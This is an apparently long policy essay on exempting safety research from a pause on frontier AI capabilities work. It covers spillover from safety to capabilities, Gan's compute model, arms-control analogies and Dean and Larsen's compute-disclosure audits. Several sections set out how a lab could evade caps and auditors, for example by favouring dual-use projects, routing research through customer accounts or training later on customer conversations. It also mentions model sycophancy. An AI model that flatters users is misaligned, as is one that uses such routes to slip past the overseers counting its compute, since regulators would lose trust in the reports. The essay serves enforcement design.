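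The study still gives an inspector reason not to treat a better score on a safety benchmark as proof that a project was safety research, since more capability might have produced the same score. The project's topic isn't proof either. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both belong to machine ethics, but their correlations with capability have opposite signs. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. Even two measures of the same property can give very different results. Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on a general knowledge test when measured by the Brier score, but only 20.1% by another common measure.

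Ren and colleagues also noticed that researchers increasingly used "scalable oversight" to describe work on giving feedback on each step of a model's reasoning and on improving mathematics scores. The term's use could have shifted this way without anyone being dishonest.

### Safety work with little spillover

Some safety problems persist as models become more capable. Sycophancy got worse, and capability explained little of the variation in models' scores on several bias tests. Progress on these problems requires something other than greater capability, so work on them is less likely to be capabilities research labeled as safety research. Some overlap remains, though, because a model that stops flattering its users is a better adviser. Ren and colleagues also cite methods that made models much harder to attack without necessarily making them more capable.

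Safety-related training can even worsen a model's calibration. In the same study, chat models, which developers train to suit their users, had calibration errors 11.5% higher on average than base models, which have only been pretrained.

There is little evidence that interpretability research greatly improves capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear whether studying a model's internal mechanisms has much practical value beyond what other techniques offer. If interpretability doesn't yet help much with safety, it probably doesn't help much with capabilities either. H3 is a counterexample, but one example in a field with hundreds of papers doesn't suggest that such cases are common.

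People who know the field well disagree about individual papers. In another thread on the same page, Hubinger recommended Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers, and a commenter objected that two papers from its previous round were not about safety. One introduced a way to generate a training signal for tasks without human labels, and according to its abstract, the method could improve the training of frontier models. Another reader was fine with about a sixth of the projects turning out not to be mainly about safety and another sixth being dual-use, because they thought other problems in safety research were bigger, but they would have felt differently in the middle of a ten-year pause that banned capabilities research.

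### What a small spillover does to a pause

Gan and the AI Futures Project both assume, in effect, that a chip-hour of safety research advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a chip-hour spent directly on capabilities, though neither measured this spillover.

Gan models the 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the lab spends 50% of its compute on capabilities research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. The danger grows with each month a capable model is in use and with each gain in capability. A regulator chooses the compute shares that make catastrophe least likely, within limits on how much service customers lose and how long any capability is delayed.

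With spillover, the pace of capabilities research for a given stock of chips and a given model is

pace ∝ (*c* + 0.2*s*)<sup>0.5</sup>

where *c* is the share of compute spent on capabilities research and *s* the share spent on safety research. Suppose the regulator raises safety from 5% to 14.5% and takes the compute from customers. The sum in brackets rises from 0.51 to about 0.53, so research goes less than 2% faster and the last capability arrives about six days early. The probability of catastrophe is 58.7%, compared with 58.1% if there were no spillover.

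The spillover has a larger effect on what the regulator should have chosen. Because customers get better models sooner, the regulator could have taken more compute from them for safety research without exceeding the limit on lost service. Knowing about the spillover would have let the regulator reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 5.4 percentage points. Gan tested 13 versions of how safety research might work, and in the ten without spillover, knowing the right version in advance would have reduced the risk by at most 0.28 points. In this model, learning whether safety work also advances capabilities therefore reduces risk more than learning how productive it is.

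Spillover does so little harm here because it adds only a couple of percentage points while the lab still spends half its compute on capabilities research. During a ban on that research, all capabilities progress would come from spillover. The next table shows the pace of research, as a percentage of full speed, when *c* = 0 in Gan's formula and different values replace 0.2.

| Capability value of a chip-hour of safety research | 5% of compute on safety | 25% of compute on safety |
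|---|---|---|
| A twentieth of a chip-hour | 7% | 16% |
| A fifth | 14% | 31% |
| A half | 22% | 49% |
| All of it, because the work is mislabelled | 30% | 67% |

This stretches the formula beyond the main rules Gan tested, which keep capabilities research at 2% of compute or more. The square root also gives the first few chips a large effect, which probably exaggerates what a small allotment can do. And if the pause also bans large training runs, better methods can't produce a stronger frontier model until it ends. But the rough size of the effect is still worrying, because with a spillover of a fifth, a lab that stopped all its capabilities research and spent 25% of its compute on safety could advance at almost a third of its normal pace.

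Gan's model is also a weaker argument against slowing down than it first seemed. Taking compute for safety research from customers works best when capabilities research uses a moderate share of the total. Once that share passes 64%, taking the compute from capabilities research reduces risk by the same amount with less loss to customers. Gan calculates from Anthropic's financial filing that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the true research share could still be below 64%. If the share is above 64%, the model supports slowing capabilities work to free compute for safety research.

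### Why honest labels still leave a loophole

A lab that pauses on its own decides what its pause means. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, counts this as an advantage in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), because the company can define the pause around its existing teams and work, which disrupts less than a definition that every lab has to share. The company would then redirect staff to alignment and products. A definition based on teams is easy to follow, but it counts everything the safety team does as safety research. When Anthropic moved more than 100 people into safety work, many came from pretraining and reinforcement learning teams, and they brought their skills and interests with them.

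Hubinger has argued that a required minimum of safety compute would be easy to enforce, because labs know exactly what they spend their compute on and many employees could report a lie. Labs' records may be less exact than that. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute goes to safety, but according to Gan, the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. The company states in its filing that it plans its compute as one pool, not by individual workload. If no one tracks what the compute is actually used for, employees can't report that a label is false.

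Even with perfect records, a lab would know more than its auditor. For example, the auditor might see only a proposal to study how models represent uncertainty, while the lab's researchers know that the training team has been stuck on that problem for months.

The lab also chooses which safety projects to fund. Suppose its managers have 100 worthwhile safety projects and enough chips for 50, and half of the 100 would also improve the next model. If they chose at random, about 25 of the funded projects would be dual-use. If they prefer projects that also benefit the company, all 50 could be, and all would still be worth doing for safety and accurately labeled as safety research. Any spillover rate measured before a pause is therefore probably too low for work done during one.

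In the argument about the fellowship papers, one commenter compared safety research at AI companies to cigarette safety research at a tobacco company, and said readers should consider whether money explains it. Others felt that talk of safetywashing attacked the researchers' motives. People writing the terms of a pause don't need to settle the question of motives, because the lab's choice of projects creates the loophole whether or not anyone is acting cynically.

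### Making the lab publish

The AI Futures Project's publication rule would apply to a lab's safety allotment, the compute it has to spend on safety research. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and produces a method worth $30 million as a head start. If the lab keeps the method secret, it comes out $20 million ahead. If the rule makes it publish immediately, the head start disappears, and the lab has spent $10 million on a method that benefits everyone equally.

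Publication removes the competitive reason to do capabilities research with the safety allotment, but it doesn't remove the spillover and may even increase it. If three labs each find a different method that makes training 2% more efficient, publication gives every lab all three methods, for a gain of about 6%. The plan is therefore more useful to a regulator who mainly fears that one lab will cheat to get ahead than to one who wants the whole industry to slow down.

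Publishing the methods would also give them to labs outside the pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and thinks much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. It supports publishing all AI research as part of an international deal, but is more cautious about the United States doing so alone. Publishing alone would do less harm if Chinese companies were going to steal the methods anyway.

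Publishing some safety research is also dangerous. Nobody should publish a test that shows how to make a virus more dangerous, and people could use published interpretability tools to remove a model's safeguards. The rule would need exceptions for such work, and the auditors would again have to judge the content of the research.

A lab might also use the published allotment for its least promising safety projects and its other compute for the valuable ones. When discussing waiting periods, the AI Futures Project mentions banning safety research outside the published allotment. That would prevent this, but it would also stop any safety work that a lab couldn't publish, such as work on faults in its real training process.

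The rule should also set a deadline for publication. Otherwise a lab could gain a head start over its rivals by waiting six months to publish.

### Starting with a small allotment

The AI Futures Project would raise the allotment from 5% to perhaps 25% only once it seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress.

The project expects that a lab could misuse the whole 5% without much harm, but that depends on what else the lab is doing. If it already uses half its compute for capabilities research, another 5% makes little difference. During a total ban, misusing the whole 5% would allow research at 30% of full speed, by Gan's formula. Five percent can also be a lot of compute. OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to compute for 2026, and 5% of that would be $2.5 billion, or about five times what it spent on the final training runs of its released models in 2024.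 Setting the first allotment in chip-hours would be safer, because it wouldn't grow with the company.

The drawback of starting small is that safety research gets little more than it has now. If Anthropic spends about 6% of its research compute on safety, the safety share of all its compute must be below 6%, because some of its chips serve customers. This rough estimate suggests that a 5% minimum might add little safety research and mostly change how much Anthropic publishes. Gan reports that Bengio and colleagues called for much more in 2024, asking that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the compute it had then secured on aligning superintelligence, but it dissolved the team responsible within a year.

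### Estimating the gain

When a lab keeps findings secret, the AI Futures Project's alternative is to have auditors estimate how much the lab gains from them and adjust its safety minimum to match. This could backfire if a higher estimate lowered the minimum, because a lab that wanted to do less safety research could deliberately choose dual-use projects. Counting the spillover toward the lab's cap on capabilities research would give it better incentives. For example, suppose the cap is 15% of compute and a lab spends 20% on safety research, with a fifth of that counted as spillover. The spillover would use four percentage points of the cap, leaving 11 for explicit capabilities research.

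The obvious way to make the estimate is to train two small models that differ only in whether they use the finding, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. But this is a capabilities experiment, and the lab would learn from the result how useful the finding is, so it shouldn't see the result until the pause ends. Small tests can also understate the most important gains, as they did with the transformer. To make a better estimate, the auditors would need access to the lab's own training methods and a lot of chips.

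A rough estimate may be good enough to start with. A regulator could count a fifth of every safety project as capabilities work and let the lab argue for less. That would put the burden of proof on the lab, which has the most information, and it fits Westover and Sheffield's preference for counting too much over counting too little. But the same fraction would apply to a misuse filter and to honesty training, so labs would have a reason to choose honesty training, which is more likely to improve the main model. The fraction would have to be lower for work that clearly stays separate from the main model.

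### Giving the compute to outsiders

The AI Futures Project would also allow a company to donate its safety allotment to independent non-profits. One commenter on Hubinger's page proposed dividing each American company's compute into 60% for customers, 15% for the company's own published safety research, 10% for outside safety research and 15% for anything else. The commenter guessed that companies were spending about half their compute on capabilities research, and that the plan might slow progress to around half its speed.

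An outside group has no next model to improve, so it has less reason to prefer dual-use projects, but it isn't completely independent. Hubinger describes Anthropic's fellowship as probably the company's main source of recruits for safety roles, and researchers who hope to work at a lab may choose problems that interest it. The lab can also read whatever they publish.

Non-profits would struggle to use so much compute well. Ten per cent of OpenAI's 2026 commitment would be $5 billion, about as much as the company spent on all its research compute in 2024, and non-profits don't have thousands of experienced engineers ready to use it. They would also need the lab's newest models, as the commenter's plan specifies, or they would be studying problems the lab was no longer working on. But each additional group with access makes theft of the weights more likely. Another commenter suggested secure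 government reading rooms where outside evaluators could examine new models. These would reduce the risk of theft, but research there would be slow.

### Keeping the findings out of the lab's models

The most direct remedy is to forbid a lab from using the results of its safety allotment in its own models. If the lab can't use a finding, it has no reason to favour dual-use projects. But much safety research is only worth doing if someone applies it. For example, a lab that learned how to stop a model from deceiving its users could not use that finding to fix the models it already runs.

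A narrower ban would let labs repair models already in use but forbid them from using the findings to train new ones. Some repairs, probably including honesty training, would make the existing models more capable. An inspector could test a model before and after each repair and reject any repair that raised its general ability too much.

How much harm the ban does then depends on the length of the pause. A lab that waits six weeks to use its findings loses little, and regains almost all of it on the first day after the pause. Over several years, however, the findings would accumulate, and a lab that could use them all at once might make a sudden leap in capabilities. The terms of the pause should therefore require the lab to introduce them gradually when it ends, with safety tests between training runs.

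## How chemical, nuclear and biological rules separate permitted research from banned work

Gas mask developers need some nerve agent to test their masks. Similarly, a lab that tests an AI model for dangerous abilities may have to train a copy to have those abilities. Governments have banned chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear tests while keeping research of this kind legal, and the United States has twice stopped funding certain experiments on viruses. Each rule needed a way to tell permitted work from banned work, such as its purpose, the quantity involved, where it happens, how open it is to outsiders, or a physical signal it gives off.

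### Chemical weapons and the one-tonne limit

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemicals mainly by purpose. Under the treaty's definitions, published on the website of its inspection body, the OPCW, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the quantity condition guards against abuse of the purpose condition. For example, a government could claim that ten tonnes of sarin were for a defence programme, but they would still count as a weapon because testing gas masks requires far less.

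The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, and it uses lists of chemicals only to decide what countries must declare and inspectors must check. Schedule 1, the strictest list, includes nerve and blister agents. It didn't include the Novichok nerve agents in 2018, when attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. The attack was still illegal under the general ban, and member states added Novichoks to the list the following year. An AI agreement could similarly ban capabilities research in general terms and keep a shorter list of activities that labs must declare.

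The limits for Schedule 1 chemicals come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention in Accordance with Article VI*, which reproduces part of the treaty.

| Where the work takes place | Permitted purposes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | 1 tonne at any time, and 1 tonne acquired per year |
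| One main site | All four | Within the national tonne, in vessels of up to 100 litres |
| One extra site for protective work | Protective | 10 kg a year |
| Other approved sites | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each |
| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each, with no declaration or inspection |

The treaty restricts protective research, the closest equivalent of AI safety research, more than medical research. A university could make 50 grams of a nerve agent to study an illness without declaring it to the OPCW, but a country that wants even one gram for protective research has to make it at its main site or the one extra site. This makes sense because protective work looks the most like weapons work.

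Governments must declare each year's production afterwards and submit their plans for the next year at least 90 days before it starts. Three countries missed that deadline for 2026, according to the OPCW (2026). Inspectors visit the declared sites and monitor them with instruments. At the smaller sites, they also check that the quantities fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted any of the chemicals. Inspectors visited Britain's main site, the defence laboratory at Porton Down, in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Anyone else in Britain who wants to hold Schedule 1 chemicals needs a licence, which lets officials keep the national total below a tonne. Officials issued 11 licences for research, medicine and pharmaceuticals that year, and only two allowed the holder to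 make the chemicals.

A one-tonne limit separates research from war fairly well because armies need far more than that. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. But an assassin needs far less than a tonne, and inspectors can only check stocks they know about. Britain blamed Russia for the attack on Sergei Skripal, less than six months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile.

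The treaty also doesn't count a factory as a weapons plant if it makes a Schedule 1 chemical as an unavoidable by-product of legal work, provided the chemical is no more than 3% of its output and the factory is open to inspection. A similar allowance would suit safety research that also improves capabilities, but capability gains, unlike chemical by-products, have no agreed unit of measurement.

To deal with undeclared sites, the treaty lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected country can't refuse. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, according to the same website's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. It may therefore have five days to prepare, although inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time. To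 protect unrelated secrets, it can cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it isn't breaking the treaty.

No country had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments had instead asked for improvised missions, in Syria and elsewhere. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter cheating, but inspectors have only exercises to learn from. In addition, 107 member states hadn't told inspectors which radio frequencies they could use.

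### Nuclear tests too small to detect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). The five recognised nuclear powers all interpret this as a "zero-yield" rule, which bans any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

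In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes an average of 0.95 more, a single split leads to about 20 in total and the reaction dies out. If each causes 1.05 more, the number of splits per generation grows about 130-fold over 100 generations. Experiments in which each split causes fewer than one more on average are called subcritical, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not ban them. The United States conducted 27 between 1997 and 2012 to study how plutonium behaves under the pressure of explosives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2013). These experiments help the country maintain its weapons without full tests, much as small training runs help a paused lab prepare for a large one.

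Physics makes the boundary exact, but outsiders can't observe it directly. They detect a test mainly from the shock waves it sends through the ground and the radioactive gases that escape. A test just above the boundary may release so little energy that distant instruments miss it. A country can also muffle, or "decouple", a larger test by setting it off inside a big underground cavity. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States imitated a decoupled test in autumn 2026, using ordinary explosives in a tunnel, to learn how to spot one.

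The American government accuses China and Russia of carrying out very small nuclear tests, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response. Inspections at the test sites could help settle the matter, but nobody can demand one under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty yet, because nine countries that must ratify it before it takes effect haven't done so. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised such an inspection in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

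The same uncertainty can lead to false accusations against a country that obeys the rule. The Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role* warns that others might mistake a subcritical experiment for a banned test. In 2023, Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, suggested that the United States, Russia and China monitor each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors, so that observers could confirm there was no chain reaction. Experts had proposed confidence-building measures at the test sites in 2005, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature. A paused lab faces a similar risk, and might want to invite observers before anyone accuses it.

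When a treaty sets a limit above zero, countries can disagree about whether one of them has exceeded it. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. American officials accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit for much of the 1980s, partly because they disagreed among themselves about how to convert the strength of a tremor into kilotons. Rock at the Soviet site carried shock waves better than rock in Nevada, so Soviet tests looked bigger than they were. In 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, which helped them agree on how to verify the limit. Countries that agreed on a limit in FLOP could likewise calibrate their instruments on a training run of known size.

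### Biological defence without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also separates permitted from banned work by purpose. Countries may keep germs and toxins only in types and quantities justified by protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty sets no numerical limits, and a weight limit would be less useful than it is for chemicals because germs multiply. Bacteria that double every half hour increase a million-fold in ten hours, so a government with a legal vial and a large fermenter could soon have an illegal stockpile.

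The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and producing biological weapons but doesn't mention research. It has no inspectors and doesn't confine defensive work to declared sites. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped create the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products but also developed weapons. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

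In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States didn't believe them but had no right to inspect the site. President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

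Western governments learned the extent of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. When British and American experts visited four of the sites in January 1991, their hosts said the work was defensive. The visitors saw equipment that seemed far too large for defence, but they had no agreed figure to compare it with. Russia later agreed to further visits, but these ended in the mid-1990s before foreigners had inspected the military laboratories.

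Honest defensive work can look like a violation. In 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see how easily terrorists could do the same. American officials called both projects defensive, but some arms control experts thought the bomb broke the Biological Weapons Convention. That same year, the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and site visits to the treaty. It argued that the visits wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets.

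### The pauses on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a germ new or stronger properties, often to learn how it might become more dangerous. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It could only ask privately funded scientists to stop.

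The pause initially stopped 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Over the next three years, NIH exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other 11 were still on hold when the pause ended in December 2017. The pause covered some work with an obvious medical use. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so scientists who wanted to test vaccines on mice had to adapt the virus to infect them, which could make it more harmful in mammals. An AI pause would have the same problem with safety tests that require a stronger model.

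NIH also had to interpret the definition in individual cases. In 2016, it considered a plan by EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, to work with a laboratory in Wuhan on combining parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that the pause didn't apply, but told EcoHealth to stop and report if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021, NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that one of the viruses made mice sicker. EcoHealth disputed this, and people still argue about whether the work was gain-of-function research.

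A trigger like this could help with AI experiments whose effects nobody can predict. For example, a lab could run an honesty-training project but have to stop if the model's general ability rose by more than a set amount. An outsider should measure the rise, because the weak point in the EcoHealth case was its reliance on the researchers' own reports.

A second pause began before the government had written the policy that was to replace it. On 5 May 2025, one day before a revised policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered an end to funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The pause was to last until a "safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy" was in place, according to the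 White House text quoted in Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). Officials missed the deadline by more than ten months. In June 2025, while the new policy was still pending, NIH issued a notice about terminating or suspending such projects, which it lists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The new policy, which the White House approved on 20 July 2026, makes the funding ban permanent. According to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, everyone involved in a project must attest that it doesn't fall into a prohibited category before funding or work can begin. An independent body will review potentially dangerous research. The policy still allows the development of essential medical products.

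The new U.S. policy keeps the order's definition of dangerous research, which lists seven outcomes, including making a germ spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Earlier rules relied on a limited list of germs, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). A definition by outcome covers germs that nobody thought to list, but it requires researchers to predict results. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports that researchers must also keep reassessing the risk as they work, and that American microbiologists fear the restrictions will weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

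The US government could stop these projects quickly because it was paying for them. It has much less of this power over frontier AI labs, which rely mainly on private money.

### What carries over to AI

Limits on quantity and place have the clearest counterparts in AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. An agreement could require labs to declare their data centres and limit the compute at each one, much as the chemical treaty limits kilograms. It could also copy the treaty's strict treatment of protective work. For example, labs might have to do all fine-tuning for dangerous abilities at one declared site with its own compute allowance, while small interpretability studies could take place anywhere.

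But small quantities matter more in AI than in chemistry. A lab that makes 99 grams of nerve agent has only 99 grams, whereas a lab that finds a better training method on eight chips can use it in a run of any size. Methods and model weights are more like germs, because anyone who has one copy can make more.

Inspectors would also have to find undeclared sites, which Scher considers the hardest part of verifying restrictions on AI research. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest using satellites and infrared cameras to find large data centres, but add that a country could hide one underground and pump its heat into a large body of water. A small cluster for experiments would be even easier to hide.

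Calling AI work "safety research" is like declaring a peaceful purpose under the weapons rules, and the Soviet case shows that such a claim is weak evidence without figures or inspections to check it. Anyone who exempts safety research from a pause should say in advance how much compute it needs, so that an inspector can notice when a project uses far more.

Openness is harder to copy because AI inspectors often need to see what the lab most wants to hide. If a lab could log off its computers, as a site can during a challenge inspection, inspectors would lose most of the evidence. Five days would also give the lab plenty of time to delete files. The chemical treaty's restricted sample tests are a better model, since they can show whether a banned substance is present without revealing a company's recipes. Harack and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, in which a data centre checked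 by both sides would run the tests and keep the underlying information private.

A nuclear explosion sends shock waves across borders, so other countries can detect it without the cooperation of the country responsible. AI training has no equivalent signal. It uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so does serving customers. Wasil and colleagues say that estimates based on energy use may reveal only large violations. AI also has no natural boundary like the start of a chain reaction, so any FLOP limit is a matter of judgement. A ban on all training would avoid arguments about where to set the limit, but inspectors would still need instruments inside the data centre to check compliance. Harack and colleagues think countries couldn't verify rules about data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

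Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at detecting secret projects, which fits what happened with Biopreparat. But Pasechnik defected about 15 years after the organisation began work, and an AI pause might last only two or three years. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers money and asylum for their families, which might persuade some to come forward sooner.

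## Accounting for a lab's compute

Dean and Larsen propose a "verified compute disclosure", in which an AI company would publish a breakdown of its compute use every two weeks and an outside auditor would check the figures. Disclosure wouldn't slow anyone down by itself, but a lab that had promised to cut its research could use it to convince rivals and the public that it had done so. If a government later imposed a cap, it could build on a system that companies had already tested.

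Lifland, who argued for these disclosures a week earlier, thinks it is essential to check the figures and desirable to publish them. A regulator could act on an auditor's private report, but a rival lab deciding whether to slow down too would probably want to see the figures itself.

### Logging every job

The company first records every job that runs on its chips, including the number of chip-hours used, the type of chip, and when the job ran. The other details it records depend on the kind of job.

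| Kind of job | Who is responsible | Other details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; the AI agent that started the job; any jobs and agents that the job started |
| External inference | Customer's account | Model; amount of text; transcript, if the company keeps one; whether the data feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Access key | The same details as for external inference, plus any research jobs launched |
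| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model; amount of text; transcript, if the company keeps one; which jobs it watches |

Dean and Larsen illustrate this with a made-up log. In one entry, a user called mchen spends 96,000 chip-hours running train.py on the dataset web-mix-v9, which is plainly a training run. In another, rlopez runs evals.py with rl-envs-v2. Going by the names, this could be a test of a finished model or an experiment with reinforcement learning tasks that will improve the next one. Whoever classifies the job has to look at the code and find out what happened to the results.

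The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start many jobs. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to improve a data filter, and the agent launches 40 small training runs to compare different versions. The links let an auditor trace all 40 runs back to that request and add up their compute. Otherwise, the runs would look unrelated, and each might seem too small to investigate. The links would also help show whether a lab had split a large training run into pieces.

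The company has promised some customers not to keep what they type, so it has no transcripts for them. For these customers, the log records only the account, the model, the chips and the amount of text. To find out whether a supposed customer is really doing AI research for the lab, an auditor would have to look at who owns the account and who pays for it.

### Turning the log into percentages

The company then has to convert all its chip-hours into one unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* does this by comparing each chip's rated speed for 8-bit operations with the H100's 1,979 trillion per second. This method is simple, but a chip's specification doesn't show how much work it does in practice, and some chips are better suited to serving customers than to training.

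The ratio used to convert newer chips into H100 equivalents can also change the share of compute that appears to go to research. Suppose a lab serves customers on 100,000 H100s and does research on 100,000 newer chips. If each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research takes 71% of the lab's compute. If each counts as two, research takes 67%, even though the lab is running the same experiments. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios in every report, which would let outsiders spot a convenient change.

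AI classifiers and people then decide which jobs count as capabilities research, a category broad enough to include safety work that also improves capabilities.

The company must also estimate how much compute was idle, including spare chips, chips that are down, and new racks that haven't started work. Otherwise, an auditor who found chip-hours missing from the account couldn't tell whether the chips had been under repair or used for secret training.

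Counting idle chips can also understate how much of a lab's active compute goes to capabilities work. A lab with 500,000 H100-equivalents that uses 330,000 for capabilities work has a capabilities share of 66%. If it receives another 100,000 and leaves them switched off, the share falls to 55% even though its research hasn't changed. A cap should therefore limit either the capabilities share of compute in use or the absolute number of chip-hours spent on capabilities work.

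### Why internal inference and customer data count

Internal inference is easy to overlook because it looks like serving customers. The same model answers requests on the same kind of chip.

Suppose a lab uses 30% of its compute for training runs and another 30% for coding agents and reinforcement learning attempts. If a rule counted only jobs that change a model's weights, the lab would report 30% instead of the true 60%. It could then replace some training experiments with more agents and appear to be slowing down. Dean and Larsen's categories would count an agent that improves training code against a cap, but not a safety test.

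An auditor also has to tell internal use from external use. Lifland points out that a lab could have its public model do AI research and then use the results internally. For example, a researcher could open an ordinary customer account, ask the model to design an experiment and copy the answer into the lab's own code. The lab's records would show that compute as serving a customer. Lifland also mentions that a lab could easily get around a waiting period on its own model by using another company's.

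When a lab trains on its customers' conversations, the compute used to answer those customers has to count toward training, because it also produced training data. Dean and Larsen count this compute even if the lab paraphrases the conversations before training on them.

A lab can decide to train on a conversation months after it took place, which can make an earlier compute report wrong. Suppose a lab reports in January that capabilities work took 20% of its compute and serving customers took 51%, and that none of the customer traffic was used for training. In April, it trains on the output from a fifth of that traffic. That adds about ten percentage points to the capabilities share for January, bringing it to about 30%. A lab could therefore stay under a cap by always training on last quarter's conversations, unless the terms of the pause require it to correct old reports or to count the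 compute when it uses the data.

Even a correct count may understate the data's value. A lab might get most of the benefit from a small, carefully chosen fraction of its traffic, such as long programming sessions in which the customer confirmed that the answer worked.

### The same lab before and after pacing

Dean and Larsen show how an invented lab's disclosure would change if it moved compute away from capabilities research.

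| Use of compute | Before pacing | After pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| **Total counted as capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other customer inference | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1% in the second column is the difference between the 20% total and the 19% for research. The original caption describes the 2% in the first column as part of the 19% for customers, but the figures add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate.

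Capabilities work's share of the lab's compute falls by 46 percentage points. Of those, 32 go to serving customers, seven to misuse classifiers and seven to other research. Most of the freed compute goes to customers rather than safety research, though other research still nearly triples. That makes the plan easier for a company to accept, since customers pay for their share. But the lab would have to find buyers for more than twice as much inference as before, and it would earn more revenue to spend on chips later.

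The lab in the example keeps 30% of its former capabilities compute. That is a looser limit than the 15% cap that Dean and Larsen expect to delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

If the lab instead tripled its compute and kept its capabilities work the same size, the reported share of compute going to that work would fall from 66% to 22%, almost the same change as in the table. The report should therefore also give total H100-equivalent hours.

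### Checking that the hours add up

Lifland gives the auditor two jobs, which are to confirm that the visible compute was used as claimed and to make sure there is no hidden compute elsewhere. For the visible compute, much of the work resembles ordinary bookkeeping:

chip-hours available = hours in the log + idle hours + unexplained hours

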